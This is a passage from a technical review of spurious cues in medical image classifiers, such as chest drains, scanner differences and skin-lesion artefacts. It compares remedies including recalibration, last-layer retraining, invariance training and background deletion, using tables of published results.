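The measured losses range from zero for hip fractures in Adelaide to 0.25 for hip fractures in New York. The loss was 0.09 for site in Parkinson's disease and 0.08 to 0.17 for drains. These figures are not strictly comparable because, for example, the hip test removed the contribution of many variables at once, while the drain tests split the cases by just one. But experiments that hold the task constant suggest some reasons for the differences.

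One factor is how easily a network can detect the cue. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) trained networks to recognise which slices of a breast MRI scan contain a tumour. For each cue, they took all the training slices with tumours from one kind of patient or scan and all the slices without tumours from another, so the cue predicted the label perfectly in training. The test images came from randomly chosen patients. The table gives the accuracy of one of their two networks.

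| Cue | Validation, cue predicts label | Test, no correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 77% |
| Image upside down | 100% | 52% |
| Strength of the scanner's magnet | 99% | 52% |
| Ethnicity | 85% | 72% |
| Menopause | 85% | 71% |
| Type of surgery planned | 70% | 74% |

All five cues were equally predictive, but only two ruined the classifier. A single slice probably shows little trace of the planned surgery, so the network had to rely on the tumour. Whether people can see a cue is a poor guide to whether a network can use it, since Won and colleagues could not tell by eye which of the two magnet strengths a scan came from.

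Cues also add less to accuracy when the disease is easier to see, which probably explains much of the contrast between the two hip classifiers. If the image shows the joint sharply, information about the scanner improves the network's predictions less. The strength of the correlation between the cue and the disease also has a large effect. In Weng and colleagues' experiment with pacemakers, the difference between the ordinary and balanced AUROC was 0.40 when every diseased image had the cue and 0.09 when three quarters did.

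How a dataset was collected largely determines that correlation. Zhang and colleagues compared a COVID-19 classifier trained on COVIDx with one trained on X-rays from the Henry Ford hospitals in Michigan, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. The COVIDx classifier scored 1.00 on its own test images but between 0.57 and 0.61 on three outside collections. The Henry Ford classifier scored 0.78 on its own test images and between 0.75 and 0.79 on the same outside collections.

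## How much diagnostic signal remains once the cues are suppressed

A classifier can fail without its cue for three reasons. Suppose the cue is a chest drain and the diagnosis is pneumothorax. The X-ray may show no other sign of pneumothorax. The lungs may show signs that the network never learned to recognise. Or the network may have learned to recognise them, but gives the drain so much weight that they barely affect the final score. Only in the last case can developers fix the problem without retraining the network or finding better images.

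Let Z be the features that the network computes from the image X, and S the score that it computes from Z. With Y for the label and A for the cue, as before,

$$I(X;Y\mid A)\;\ge\; I(Z;Y\mid A)\;\ge\; I(S;Y\mid A)$$

The first term, the conditional mutual information, measures how much the image can lower the average cross-entropy of a prediction that already uses the drain. In the Munich table, knowing about the drain lowers the cross-entropy from 0.56 to 0.38. The rest of the image can therefore lower it by at most another 0.38, and can't lower it at all if the lungs are unreadable. The inequalities hold because the features cannot contain more information about the disease than the image does, and a score cannot contain more than the features.

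A good score proves that the features and the image contain signal, but a bad score is only weak evidence that they don't, because the signal may still be in the features, or a better network might have found it in the image.

The simplest test is to compute AUROC separately for patients with and without the cue, so that the cue cannot help with the ranking. Pedersen and colleagues trained small classifiers on the frozen features of MedCLIP, a network pretrained on chest X-rays and radiology reports. For pneumothorax in ChestX-ray14, AUROC was 0.839 overall, 0.840 among images labelled as having a drain and 0.812 among the others. If the drain labels are accurate, nearly all of the performance survives. However, the automatic labeller marked drains in 46% of the test images without a pneumothorax, which seems too many, and the researchers also found drains that it missed. If each group contains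 patients both with and without drains, the classifier can still use the drain to rank them.

Their results for PadChest, where the cue was the scanner's manufacturer, do not depend on such labels. Of the 82 test images with a pneumothorax, 78 came from Philips equipment, compared with only about half of the other images. A classifier that used only the manufacturer would have an AUROC of 0.73. The trained classifier scored 0.875 overall and 0.80 on the Philips images alone, so some diagnostic signal remains when the manufacturer is held constant. The Philips estimate is rough because it is based on only 78 cases, and the other manufacturer's four cases are too few to give a useful estimate.

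### Recalibrating the score

Kina and Petersen argue that the final score is often at fault. Ordinary training tends to make a classifier calibrated within each cue group, meaning that about 80% of drained patients with a score of 0.80 have a pneumothorax. Such a classifier has to start from a high probability for drained patients and a low one for undrained patients. On a balanced test set, its scores are therefore too high for drained patients and too low for undrained patients. Kina and Petersen found this pattern in a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a frozen encoder for medical images.

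Their remedy converts every score to what it would have been if the disease were equally common in both groups. For a score r from a group with prevalence π_g, the score at a common prevalence π* is

$$f(r)=\frac{a\,r}{a\,r+b\,(1-r)},\qquad a=\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_g},\quad b=\frac{1-\pi^*}{1-\pi_g}$$

Suppose that 75% of drained patients and 25% of undrained ones have a pneumothorax, and that the common prevalence is 50%.

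| | Drain | No drain |
|---|---|---|
| Original score r | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| a r | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| b (1 − r) | 0.400 | 0.467 |
| Recalibrated score | 0.57 | 0.56 |

The formula divides the odds by three for the patient with a drain and multiplies them by three for the patient without one. The original scores differ by 0.50, but nearly all of that difference came from the drain, and the rest of the two X-rays gives almost equally strong evidence of disease. A different common prevalence would multiply every patient's odds by the same number, so it would not change the ranking.

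Real scores are rarely calibrated well enough to use the formula directly. Kina and Petersen instead fitted a curve from scores to probabilities on the validation images, separately for drained and undrained patients. They weighted the images so that diseased and healthy ones counted equally in each group, and left the network unchanged.

The test used two training sets in which 75% of pneumothorax images had a drain and 75% of healthy images did not. One set had 2,307 images from CheXpert and the other had 8,460 from SIIM-ACR. In the next table, "aligned" images show pneumothorax with a drain or healthy lungs without one, and "inverted" images show pneumothorax without a drain or healthy lungs with one. The figures are mean AUROC over ten training runs.

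| Network | Aligned, before | Aligned, after | Inverted, before | Inverted, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP (frozen), CheXpert | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.87 |
| MedImageInsight (frozen), CheXpert | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| DenseNet, SIIM-ACR | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.73 |

The first row supports their argument well. Recalibration barely changes the order of patients who have the same drain status, so it cannot add diagnostic information. If the DenseNet had detected only the drain, both of its figures would have moved to 0.50. Both moved to 0.73, so its original score must already have contained information beyond the drain. Most of the original 0.995 came from telling drained patients from undrained ones, so the fall from that figure does not reflect a loss of diagnostic ability.

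A classifier with useful lung features could still have produced the original AUROC of 0.23. Suppose that the lungs alone give an AUROC of 0.73, with normally distributed scores, and that a classifier correctly combines those scores with the presence of a drain, at the 75% and 25% prevalences. It would score 0.99 on the aligned images and 0.12 on the inverted ones, so a three-to-one correlation is enough to push a classifier that can read lungs far below chance.

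Kina and Petersen also built a version that works during training. It penalises the gap between the average scores of drained and undrained images with the same label, which is a weak form of conditional invariance because it equalises only the averages. On MedImageInsight, it gave 0.77 for aligned images and 0.89 for inverted ones.

### Doubts about the recalibration results

The CheXpert figures come from 100 test images, 25 for each combination of drain and disease. An AUROC of 0.73 from 25 diseased and 25 healthy images has a standard error of about 0.07. Kina and Petersen often report a far smaller spread, such as 0.003 for recalibrated MedImageInsight on aligned images, but this measures variation between training runs, not how much the result might change with other patients.

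After recalibration, both frozen encoders had higher AUROCs on inverted images than on aligned ones, by 0.16 for MedImageInsight. If the scores were well calibrated and had symmetric distributions, the two AUROCs would be equal even if drained pneumothoraces were harder to see. The gap suggests that the correction went too far and that a drain now lowers the score for pneumothorax. Removing the drain's influence exactly would probably put both AUROCs near 0.80. The gap could also be due to chance, since it is slightly less than two standard errors, and the correction seems to have been too weak on SIIM-ACR.

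The method also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain. A hospital could use an automatic detector, but mistakes would be serious, because the method lowers the scores of patients with drains and raises the scores of those without. If the detector wrongly reports a drain in the undrained patient from the example, the score of 0.30 falls to 0.13 instead of rising to 0.56, and the hospital may miss an untreated pneumothorax. Kina and Petersen could discard images when their drain detector was unsure, but a hospital can't. Their training-time version avoids this problem because it needs drain labels only for the training images.

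The same requirement complicates their comparison with last-layer retraining. On the CheXpert DenseNet, recalibration reached a harmonic mean of 0.73 across aligned and inverted images, compared with 0.56 for retraining. They conclude that retraining may be unnecessary, but part of recalibration's advantage may come from using each test patient's drain label, which the retrained layer did not use.

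Finally, recalibration corrects for only one cue, the chest drain. Drained patients may also differ from undrained ones in posture, other tubes or severity of illness, and any such difference that shows in the image and predicts pneumothorax within either group still contributes to the 0.73. The New York hip classifier's AUROC fell to 0.52 only after matching on many variables, so adjusting for a few can leave much of the spurious signal in place.

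### Whether the features captured the disease

If a new last layer trained on balanced data can detect the disease, the original classifier's features already contained the diagnostic information, even if its score did not reflect it. Kirichenko and colleagues found that this retraining could succeed even when the original classifier had a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, used the test to compare training methods. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with Group DRO. After they retrained the last layer of each network, it was 91.1% for ordinary training and 90% for Group DRO. Group DRO had therefore mainly improved how the last layer weighted the features, not the features themselves. They found the same on their other benchmarks.

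However, Waterbirds may be too easy a test for medical purposes. A network pretrained on everyday photographs reached 88.2% with only a new last layer, before it was trained on Waterbirds, and 92.9% afterwards. Pretraining had already supplied most of the features needed to recognise birds. It is less likely to supply features for detecting the faint line at the edge of a collapsed lung, so a network has to learn those from X-rays in which the drain is much easier to see.

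Izmailov and colleagues' results on ChestX-ray14 fit this concern. They computed AUROC separately for drained and undrained pneumothoraces, against the same healthy images, and took the lower figure. Retraining the last layer often did not raise that figure. They suggest that the original classifiers already weighted their features correctly. If so, the remaining weakness lies in the features or the images, and no correction to the score will remove it. Kina and Petersen's result need not contradict this, because they selected images with an obvious drain status and set the correlation themselves, which left more to correct in the score.

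*Freeze then Train* (2022) gives a theoretical reason to expect such failures. In its model, ordinary training learns the real features well only if they leave much less of the label unexplained than the spurious ones do. Otherwise, training can make the features worse than the pretrained ones it started from. By this account, a classifier trained with an unreliable cue should still learn to detect a large, obvious pneumothorax, but it may not learn to detect a subtle one that nearly always comes with a drain. Small datasets make this harder because they contain few counterexamples from which to learn the subtle signs.

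Retraining the last layer can also appear to recover more diagnostic signal than it does. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* applied the method to skin images in which only benign lesions had coloured patches. The balanced retraining set had 120 malignant and 120 benign images, with patches pasted into 60 of the malignant ones. The table gives accuracy.

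| Test images | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64% | 86% |
| Malignant, patch pasted in | 65% | 99% |
| Benign, no patch | 94% | 78% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 96% |

The gain in the first row does not appear to be recovered signal, because the third row shows a similar loss. Assuming bell-shaped score distributions, the results for lesions without a patch correspond to an AUROC of about 0.92 before retraining and 0.90 after. The new layer was no better at telling which of these lesions were malignant. It mainly called more of them malignant, probably because malignant images made up half of the balanced set and only 12% of the original training set.

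The retrained layer also did much better on lesions with a patch than on those without, whether malignant or benign. It may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones, which would make the patch a cue again. Some features responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but switched to the patch when there was one. The last layer can only change the weight of such a feature, so it cannot keep the response to the lesion and discard the response to the patch.

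### Cues that carry information about the disease

For a cue that is visible in the image, the total information about the disease splits into two parts:

$$I(X;Y)=I(A;Y)+I(X;Y\mid A)$$

Suppressing a cue removes whatever accuracy the classifier gained from it. With a chest drain, this loses nothing of clinical value, because a doctor has already made the diagnosis by the time the drain is in place. Suppressing age and sex can remove useful diagnostic information, because many diseases are more common in some groups.

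Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023) point out in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* that a breast cancer classifier cannot be accurate if it flags men and women equally often, because the disease is more common in women. Zhao and Gordon's error bound generalizes this to any difference in prevalence. Conditional invariance avoids this problem, but Petersen and colleagues object that the features may then no longer show how ill a patient is. Conditional invariance requires diseased men and diseased women to have the same distribution of features. If, for example, 80% of diseased men and 40% of diseased women have a severe form, the network must represent some women with mild disease in the same way as men with severe disease.

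The disease may also be harder to see in one group, for instance because breast tissue covers part of the lung. The classifier should then be less certain about that group, but invariance does not allow this difference in certainty.

Petersen and colleagues also warn against treating every trace of sex or age in the features as a fault. Even if a network has learned only signs of disease, its features will still partly predict a patient's sex if those signs are more common in one sex. It is also unclear which differences between the sexes a classifier should ignore. Turning a woman's X-ray into a man's could mean changing the shape of the torso, the size of the organs or the way the disease presents, and some of these affect the diagnosis.

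Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, measured the drawbacks of invariance to sex on CheXpert. They removed half of the images of women with the disease, which made it rarer among women than among men, and trained networks with and without the invariance. For each sex, the average predicted risk differs from the true rate of disease by some amount, and the calibration gap in the table is the difference between those two amounts.

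| Task and measure | Ordinary | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid in the lungs, AUROC | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Sex predicted from features, AUROC | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Calibration gap | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Enlarged heart, AUROC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Sex predicted from features, AUROC | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Calibration gap | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.05 |

Removing most of the information about sex lowered AUROC by only 0.01, so nearly all of the diagnostic signal on these X-rays was independent of sex. The greater harm was to calibration, which AUROC does not measure. With marginal invariance, the predicted risk of fluid in the lungs was off by ten percentage points more for one sex than for the other.

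Marginal invariance lowered AUROC more on data other than images. When Parikh and colleagues predicted outcomes from Dutch census records, it reduced AUROC from 0.90 to 0.71, while conditional invariance gave 0.89. The size of the group difference does not fully explain the contrast with X-rays, because marginal invariance still lowered AUROC by 0.07 on a set of credit records, where ordinary training flagged the two groups at more similar rates than on the X-rays. The X-ray result may therefore not hold for other diseases or cues. No method removed the information completely.

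Developers can also keep the cue and adjust its influence for each hospital. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, train a classifier to predict the disease and the cue together, and then reweight its output:

$$p_{\text{new}}(y,a\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\text{train}}(y,a\mid x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(y,a)}{p_{\text{train}}(y,a)}$$

The fraction compares how common each combination of disease and cue is at the new hospital with how common it is in the training data. The method estimates the new frequencies from unlabelled images. It starts from the training frequencies, uses them to estimate probabilities for each image, averages those probabilities to get better estimates of the frequencies, and repeats. Adding the results for a = 0 and a = 1 gives the probability of disease. Unlike Kina and Petersen's recalibration, the method needs no cue labels for new patients, because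 the classifier estimates the cue.

Sun and colleagues tested the method on detecting fluid around the lung in CheXpert, with sex as the cue and a simple classifier on top of a frozen encoder. They trained the classifier on data where sex and disease were strongly correlated and tested it on 21 mixtures, ranging from that correlation to its reverse. The classifier with ordinary training got steadily worse as the correlation changed, while invariant classifiers performed about the same throughout. The adapted classifier matched the invariant ones where sex and disease were unrelated and did better where they were correlated in either direction, because sex then helped with ambiguous images.

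This adaptation works only if each combination of disease and cue looks the same at both hospitals. It is also more suitable when the cue is the patient's sex than when it is a chest drain. At a hospital where most pneumothorax patients have a drain, the adapted classifier would lower the scores of patients without one. That might raise its overall AUROC, but the patients with lower scores are the ones who still need treatment.

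### Accuracy that depends on fragile features

Some of the signal in an image may come from patterns that no one can name, such as fine texture. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) studied features that predict the label but reverse under a tiny, deliberately chosen change to the pixels. They used five sets of small medical images, including tissue slides, retinal scans and chest X-rays.

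Researchers tested how well a network can classify images using only fragile patterns, which tiny pixel changes can alter. They took images that a network classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels, so that the network assigned each image to a randomly chosen class. They then labelled each image with that class. To a person, the images look unchanged and wrongly labelled, so only the fragile patterns match the new labels. A second network trained on these images still reached a balanced accuracy of 59% on ordinary tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 82% on chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%.

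Mouton and colleagues trained networks to give nearly the same output before and after the most disruptive small change to an image they could find, which discourages reliance on fragile features. Balanced accuracy fell by about 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The next table shows the two datasets with the largest reported losses, along with the average result on images with added noise, blur and similar damage.

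| Images | All features | Fragile features discouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, undamaged | 88.6% | 76.1% |
| Tissue slides, damaged | 24.9% | 45.8% |
| Retinal scans, undamaged | 82.9% | 72.6% |
| Retinal scans, damaged | 27.7% | 60.9% |

On damaged images, the networks that relied less on fragile features did better on every dataset except the chest X-rays. When image quality changed, the other networks therefore lost much of the accuracy they had gained from fragile features.

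These losses do not measure reliance on spurious cues. A fragile pattern may be scanner noise or a real change in tissue texture too fine for people to see, and some spurious cues, such as a drain, are too obvious for small pixel changes to hide. The images were also only 32 pixels wide, which removes most fine detail, and the damage was artificial. Mouton and colleagues did not try adding similar damage to the training images, which might have narrowed the gap while losing less accuracy.

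## Direct comparisons and the conditions that favour each approach

Most experiments so far have tested only deletion or only invariance training, and their results are hard to compare because the images, cues and networks differ. Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models*, were among the first to apply both to the same medical images.

### Background replacement and adversarial training

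The researchers hand-labelled seven artefacts in the ISIC and teaching-atlas images that Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues had used to test classifiers with the lesion covered. The artefacts were dark corners, hair, rulers, ink, coloured patches, and the borders and bubbles of the gel that dermatologists put between the skin and the lens. No single artefact correlated strongly with malignancy. To make the test harder, they strengthened the correlations in the training set and reversed them in the test set.

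The deletion method kept the lesion and replaced everything around it with the average of all the training images, so every image had the same background in training and testing. This removes patches and dark corners but leaves any hair, bubbles or ruler marks that lie on the lesion.

For invariance training, they used an adversarial method called Learning Not To Learn. They first trained a network to diagnose lesions, then attached seven cue heads, one for each artefact, and trained for another 100 passes through the data with the gradients from those heads reversed. The table gives mean AUROC over five splits of the data. The external images come from the atlas, which has both magnified (dermoscopic) and ordinary (clinical) photographs.

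| Remedy | Network | Inverted | External, dermoscopic | External, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet18 | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Background replaced | ResNet18 | 0.624 | 0.705 | – |
| Adversarial | ResNet18 | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |
| None | Inceptionv4 | 0.526 | 0.785 | 0.634 |
| Background replaced | Inceptionv4 | 0.558 | 0.724 | – |
| Adversarial | ResNet152 | 0.545 | 0.784 | 0.701 |

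With ResNet18, deletion did better on the inverted set and adversarial training did better on the external images. The evidence from the larger networks is weaker. Background replacement gained only 0.03 on the inverted set with Inceptionv4, and the adversarial method was tested on a different network, ResNet152, with no untreated version in the table. Its score of 0.701 on clinical photographs is well above Inceptionv4's 0.634, but part of that gain may come from the choice of network, since even the untreated ResNet18 did better than Inceptionv4 on those photographs.

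The results on the two test sets probably differ because artefacts in the inverted set point to the wrong diagnosis, so removing most of them at once helps a great deal. The atlas has no patches or gel borders, so there is less to gain there, and replacing the background also discards real skin. In a separate experiment without the strengthened correlations, background replacement lowered AUROC from 0.863 to 0.815 on ISIC and from 0.835 to 0.771 on the atlas. Imperfect lesion outlines may explain some of the loss on the atlas, where a segmentation network had drawn them.

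Bissoto, Valle and Avila conclude that developers should deal with cues in the features rather than the pixels, because hair, gel bubbles and even rulers often lie on top of the lesion, where changing the background can't remove them. But they did not test inpainting on the lesion itself. Their adversarial method, which could in principle have handled such artefacts, scored 0.11 below background replacement on the inverted set with the only network that allows a direct comparison.

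### Cleaning only the test images

In *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison with other versions of both remedies. They trained on 12,360 ISIC images and used detectors to label the same seven artefacts. For invariance training, they used Group DRO with a separate group for each combination of artefacts and diagnosis. For deletion, they replaced the skin around the lesion with random coloured noise and enlarged the lesion to fill the frame.

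They cleaned only the test images. The network still trained on uncleaned images, so this is not preprocessing in the usual sense. In the strongest version of the test, five of the seven artefacts had opposite correlations with melanoma in the training and test sets (0.35 and −0.34 for rulers). The table gives AUROC on that test set.

| Training | Original test images | Cleaned test images |
|---|---|---|
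| Ordinary | 0.58 | just over 0.72 |
| Group DRO | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Cleaning the test images helped more than changing the training. An ordinary network must therefore have learned useful features of the lesion, even though its score on the original images was close to chance. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Group DRO, because the researchers chose its settings using validation images that had the same correlations as the training images. When they chose the settings using the test distribution, which developers can't do in practice, Group DRO's AUROC reached 0.77.

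The ranking of the methods changed again on external images. Combining Group DRO with cleaning was best on one of four collections and worse than the alternatives on the other three. Group DRO alone beat ordinary training on one of those three, and on a second when the training correlations were strong. Ordinary training remained best on the third.

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues suggest that the networks scored poorly on the cleaned images because they had also been using unlabelled cues in the background, which would make the other external scores too optimistic. They think it unlikely that the noisy background lowered the scores, because the same noise did no harm on the inverted ISIC images. That argument is weak because the benefit of removing misleading artefacts from the inverted set could hide harm from the noise, and cleaning did lower AUROC on ISIC test sets with weaker correlations.

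### Erasing the background or training the network to ignore it

The best comparison for chest X-rays comes from Bassi, Dertkigil and Cavalli (2024), in *Improving deep neural network generalization and robustness to background bias*. Both of their remedies relied on automatically drawn lung outlines. In the first, one network found the lungs and erased everything else, and a second network classified the result. In the second, called ISNet, the classifier received the whole X-ray, and training penalised it for using anything outside the lungs. At each step, ISNet traces the network's output back to the pixels to get a heat map R. In simplified form, its loss is

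$$\text{loss} = \text{cross-entropy} + \lambda \sum_{v} (1-M_v)\,|R_v|$$

where the mask M is 1 inside the lungs and 0 outside. This resembles the loss that Tinauer and colleagues used for brain scans, except that it penalises relevance outside the mask instead of rewarding relevance inside it. ISNet needs no masks once training ends.

In one experiment, every training image had a background shape, such as a triangle or circle, that indicated the diagnosis. The first three rows of the table show the F1 score for telling COVID-19, other pneumonia and healthy lungs apart when the test images had the same shapes, no shapes or misleading ones. The last two rows show AUROC at new hospitals for networks trained without artificial shapes.

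| Test | Ordinary training | Background erased | ISNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same shapes (F1) | 0.775 | 0.618 | 0.775 |
| No shapes (F1) | 0.434 | 0.619 | 0.775 |
| Misleading shapes (F1) | 0.195 | 0.618 | 0.775 |
| COVID-19, new hospitals (AUROC) | 0.808 | 0.833 | 0.952 |
| Tuberculosis, new hospitals (AUROC) | 0.576 | 0.667 | 0.809 |

Both remedies stopped the classifier from relying on the shapes, so something else must explain the difference between 0.62 and 0.775. The cause could be the outline of the lung mask or the tissue it removed. On photographs of dogs and faces, the two remedies scored nearly the same, which suggests that the problem comes from lung masks rather than from erasing backgrounds in general.

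Two earlier methods that also penalise heat maps did much worse than ISNet. On COVID-19 at new hospitals they scored 0.775 and 0.724, below ordinary training. On tuberculosis they scored 0.728 and 0.676, about the same as erasing the background or slightly better. The result therefore favours ISNet, which Bassi and colleagues developed themselves, rather than invariance training in general.

The tuberculosis data also had no counterexamples to the link between an X-ray's source and its label. All the patients with tuberculosis came from one collection and all the healthy ones from another, so rebalancing could not have helped. Both remedies still improved the results because they used lung outlines, which mark where evidence of the disease could be. This improvement would not have appeared in an internal test. On images from the training sources, ordinary training had an F1 score above 0.985,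 compared with 0.974 for ISNet and 0.955 for erasing the background.

### Where the cue lies

Deletion suits a cue that is in a known region away from the anatomy. The coloured patches beside moles and the text on ultrasound scans roughly fit, and deleting them restored much of the lost performance. If nobody knows what the cue is, developers can still crop to the organ or use a penalty like ISNet's, as long as the cue lies outside the organ. Rebalancing and feature penalties need a label for the cue, so someone must have identified it first.

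A diffuse cue is much harder to delete, and many training methods also fail on it. Boland and colleagues tested CutMix, which replaces a random rectangle in each training image with a piece of another image and mixes the labels in proportion. Like preprocessing, CutMix does not adapt to what the classifier learns. They used chest X-rays in which an artificial cue agreed with the label in 95% of images, and measured the gap in sensitivity between images that followed this correlation and images that broke it. CutMix reduced the gap from 0.91 to 0.33 when the cue was a fixed square, and from 0.79 to 0.14 when the square moved. When the cue was noise, CutMix did no better than ordinary training, leaving distillation as the only method in this comparison that helped substantially.

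### Labels and counterexamples

When cue labels and counterexamples are plentiful, rebalancing is a sensible first choice. It takes almost no extra work, and in the benchmark by Müller and Berens it matched the best feature penalties on chest X-rays. Labels for visible artefacts are often easy to obtain. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei found surgical ink with a colour threshold and checked the results by eye, and they note that people without medical training can usually recognise such artefacts quickly. Deletion also requires the artefact's position, which takes longer to record unless it is always the same.

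Counterexamples are harder to get. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that medical datasets are often small and costly to collect, which makes it more likely that few images lack the cue. Deletion has an advantage here because it needs no counterexamples, and it helped Mikolaj and colleagues even when every ultrasound scan in the training set had marks.

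A lack of counterexamples makes traces left by deleting a cue more dangerous, so developers need to edit images from the other class in the same way. If they can collect a few real counterexamples instead, these may help more than better inpainting, as Mikolaj and colleagues found when they added unmarked scans.

### What the hospital can run

A classifier trained on cleaned images usually needs cleaned images when it is deployed, too. When Bassi and colleagues removed the lung-finding step from their two-network system and gave the second network whole X-rays, its F1 score for COVID-19 fell from 0.645 to 0.217. Nauta and colleagues saw a similar failure with patches. Invariance training is the safer choice if a hospital can't run the same cleaning software on every image, or if the software often fails on the hospital's images.

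A hospital that has bought a finished classifier may be unable to retrain it, in which case it can only change the input or the output. Cleaning the test images raised the inverted AUROC of an ordinary skin classifier from 0.58 to 0.72 without retraining. The hospital can also recalibrate the output if it knows which patients have the cue. The poor external results for cleaned skin images are a reason to test either change locally first.

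Training time rarely determines which approach to choose. SilverLining's cleaning step took a few minutes for 10,000 X-rays, and ISNet does not slow the finished classifier.

### Frozen encoders

When the encoder is frozen, developers can still delete a cue from the image before encoding, but invariance training can change only the layers added after the encoder. In *Hospital-Specific Bias in Patch-Based Pathology Models*, Zhang (2025) tested this kind of training on microscope images of two types of breast cancer from four hospitals, using gradient reversal to train a small layer between the frozen encoder and the classifier so that the hospital would be harder to predict. For one encoder, the AUROC for predicting the hospital fell from 0.96 to 0.51, while the AUROC for predicting the cancer type barely changed (0.98 to 0.97). For another encoder, the hospital remained fairly easy to predict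 (AUROC 0.76).

The test images came from the same four hospitals as the training images, and Zhang had balanced the hospitals and types of cancer beforehand. The experiment therefore shows that hiding the hospital's identity need not harm diagnosis, but not whether it helps at a fifth hospital. Zhang also does not report training a new classifier to predict the hospital from the altered features, as Zhao and colleagues did with a new cue head for CF-Net. This check matters because traces of a bias can persist in an encoder's features after developers try to project it out, as Cajas and colleagues note.

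Retraining the encoder is a better option for developers who can change it. In *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, Filiot, Thaeter and colleagues (2026) retrained ten encoders for microscope slides to make them less sensitive to scanners and stains. The average robustness index, which is high when images with similar features share a tissue type rather than a hospital, rose from 0.72 to 0.87. Accuracy also improved slightly, so there was no general trade-off between the two. For example, the mean correlation between predicted and measured gene activity rose from 0.398 to 0.411.

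Their results also carried over to five hospitals that had supplied no images for fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the features of one encoder, Phikon-v2, formed clusters that matched the hospital and had no relation to whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, the clusters matched the presence of cancer and had almost no relation to the hospital. The method worked less well on the older Phikon encoder, whose index on the same images rose only from 0.01 to 0.24.

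### Several cues at once

Cropping or replacing the background removes every cue outside the organ in one step, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Training methods become more complicated with each added cue. Seven artefacts, each present or absent, and two diagnoses give 256 possible groups for Group DRO. Bissoto, Barata and colleagues had images for just over 90 of these groups. The average was fewer than 140 images per group, and rare combinations had far fewer.

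Adversarial heads may also interfere with one another. Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei suspect that this happened in the 2020 skin study, which never tested its seven heads separately. In their experiments with one large network, the average AUROC over five external sets was 0.76 with ordinary training and 0.80 with one head against camera type. Adding a second head against rulers lowered it to 0.78. These differences are small, but they give no reason to add a head for every known artefact. A single penalty for several cues, as in MIMM-X, avoids some of this trouble.

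When the cues lie on or inside the organ, cropping does not help, and developers have to decide which cues matter. Pasting in or removing one artefact at a time can show which ones change the classifier's diagnosis.

### A corner marker, a ruler and scanner noise

The next table applies these conditions to three common cues.

| | Marker in the corner of an X-ray | Ruler across a skin lesion | Scanner noise that differs between hospitals |
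|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers mark its pixels? | Yes, often by position alone | Yes | No |
| Does it overlap the disease? | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Source of cue labels | Not needed | Quick inspection | Hospital records |
| Counterexamples | Not needed | Usually available | Only if hospitals supply both sick and healthy patients |
| First remedy to try | Deletion | Rebalancing | Invariance training |

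Developers can remove the corner marker by blacking out the same rectangle in every X-ray, with or without a marker, both in training and in the clinic. This method doesn't need a detector, which could miss some markers, and the rectangle can't predict the label because every image has it. Developers should check that the rectangle doesn't cover the top of a lung, where a small pneumothorax may be visible.

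Deleting the marker may not be enough, because it can be a proxy for something that also shows elsewhere in the image. *RoentMod* describes how side markers can reveal the clinical setting of an X-ray, and outpatients are usually healthier than inpatients. In PadChest, the letter "R" likewise appears alongside a particular manufacturer's noise pattern. After covering the corner, developers can train a separate network to predict the setting or the manufacturer from the remaining image. If the network succeeds, the image still contains a diffuse cue that they need to address.

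A ruler in a fixed position poses a similar problem to the marker. In HAM10000, a widely used set of skin images, a ruler often appears in the upper right corner. *CAMEO* (2026) uses heat maps to outline the lesion and ignores everything in the top 30% and right 40% of the image to keep the ruler out of the outline. This rule is easy to apply, but it would also ignore any part of a lesion in that corner.

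If the ruler crosses the lesion, it is better to leave the ruler in place and train the classifier to ignore it, because inpainting would have to invent tissue where colour and texture matter most for the diagnosis. Rulers correlated only weakly with melanoma (0.14) in the unaltered ISIC training data, so there should be plenty of melanomas without rulers and benign lesions with them, and rebalancing should work. Adversarial training is a reasonable alternative if one of those groups is missing, as one was when Bevan and Atapour-Abarghouei used it against rulers. Neither method recovers the tissue under the ruler, so some loss of accuracy is unavoidable when the ruler covers an important part of the lesion.

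Researchers have studied scanner noise most closely in pathology, where staining differences add to scanner differences. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten encoders. A classifier could identify the hospital from the features of nine of them with 93% to 99% accuracy, according to the summary in *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), and the encoders' mistakes in classifying tissue often came from confusing it with other tissue from the same hospital.

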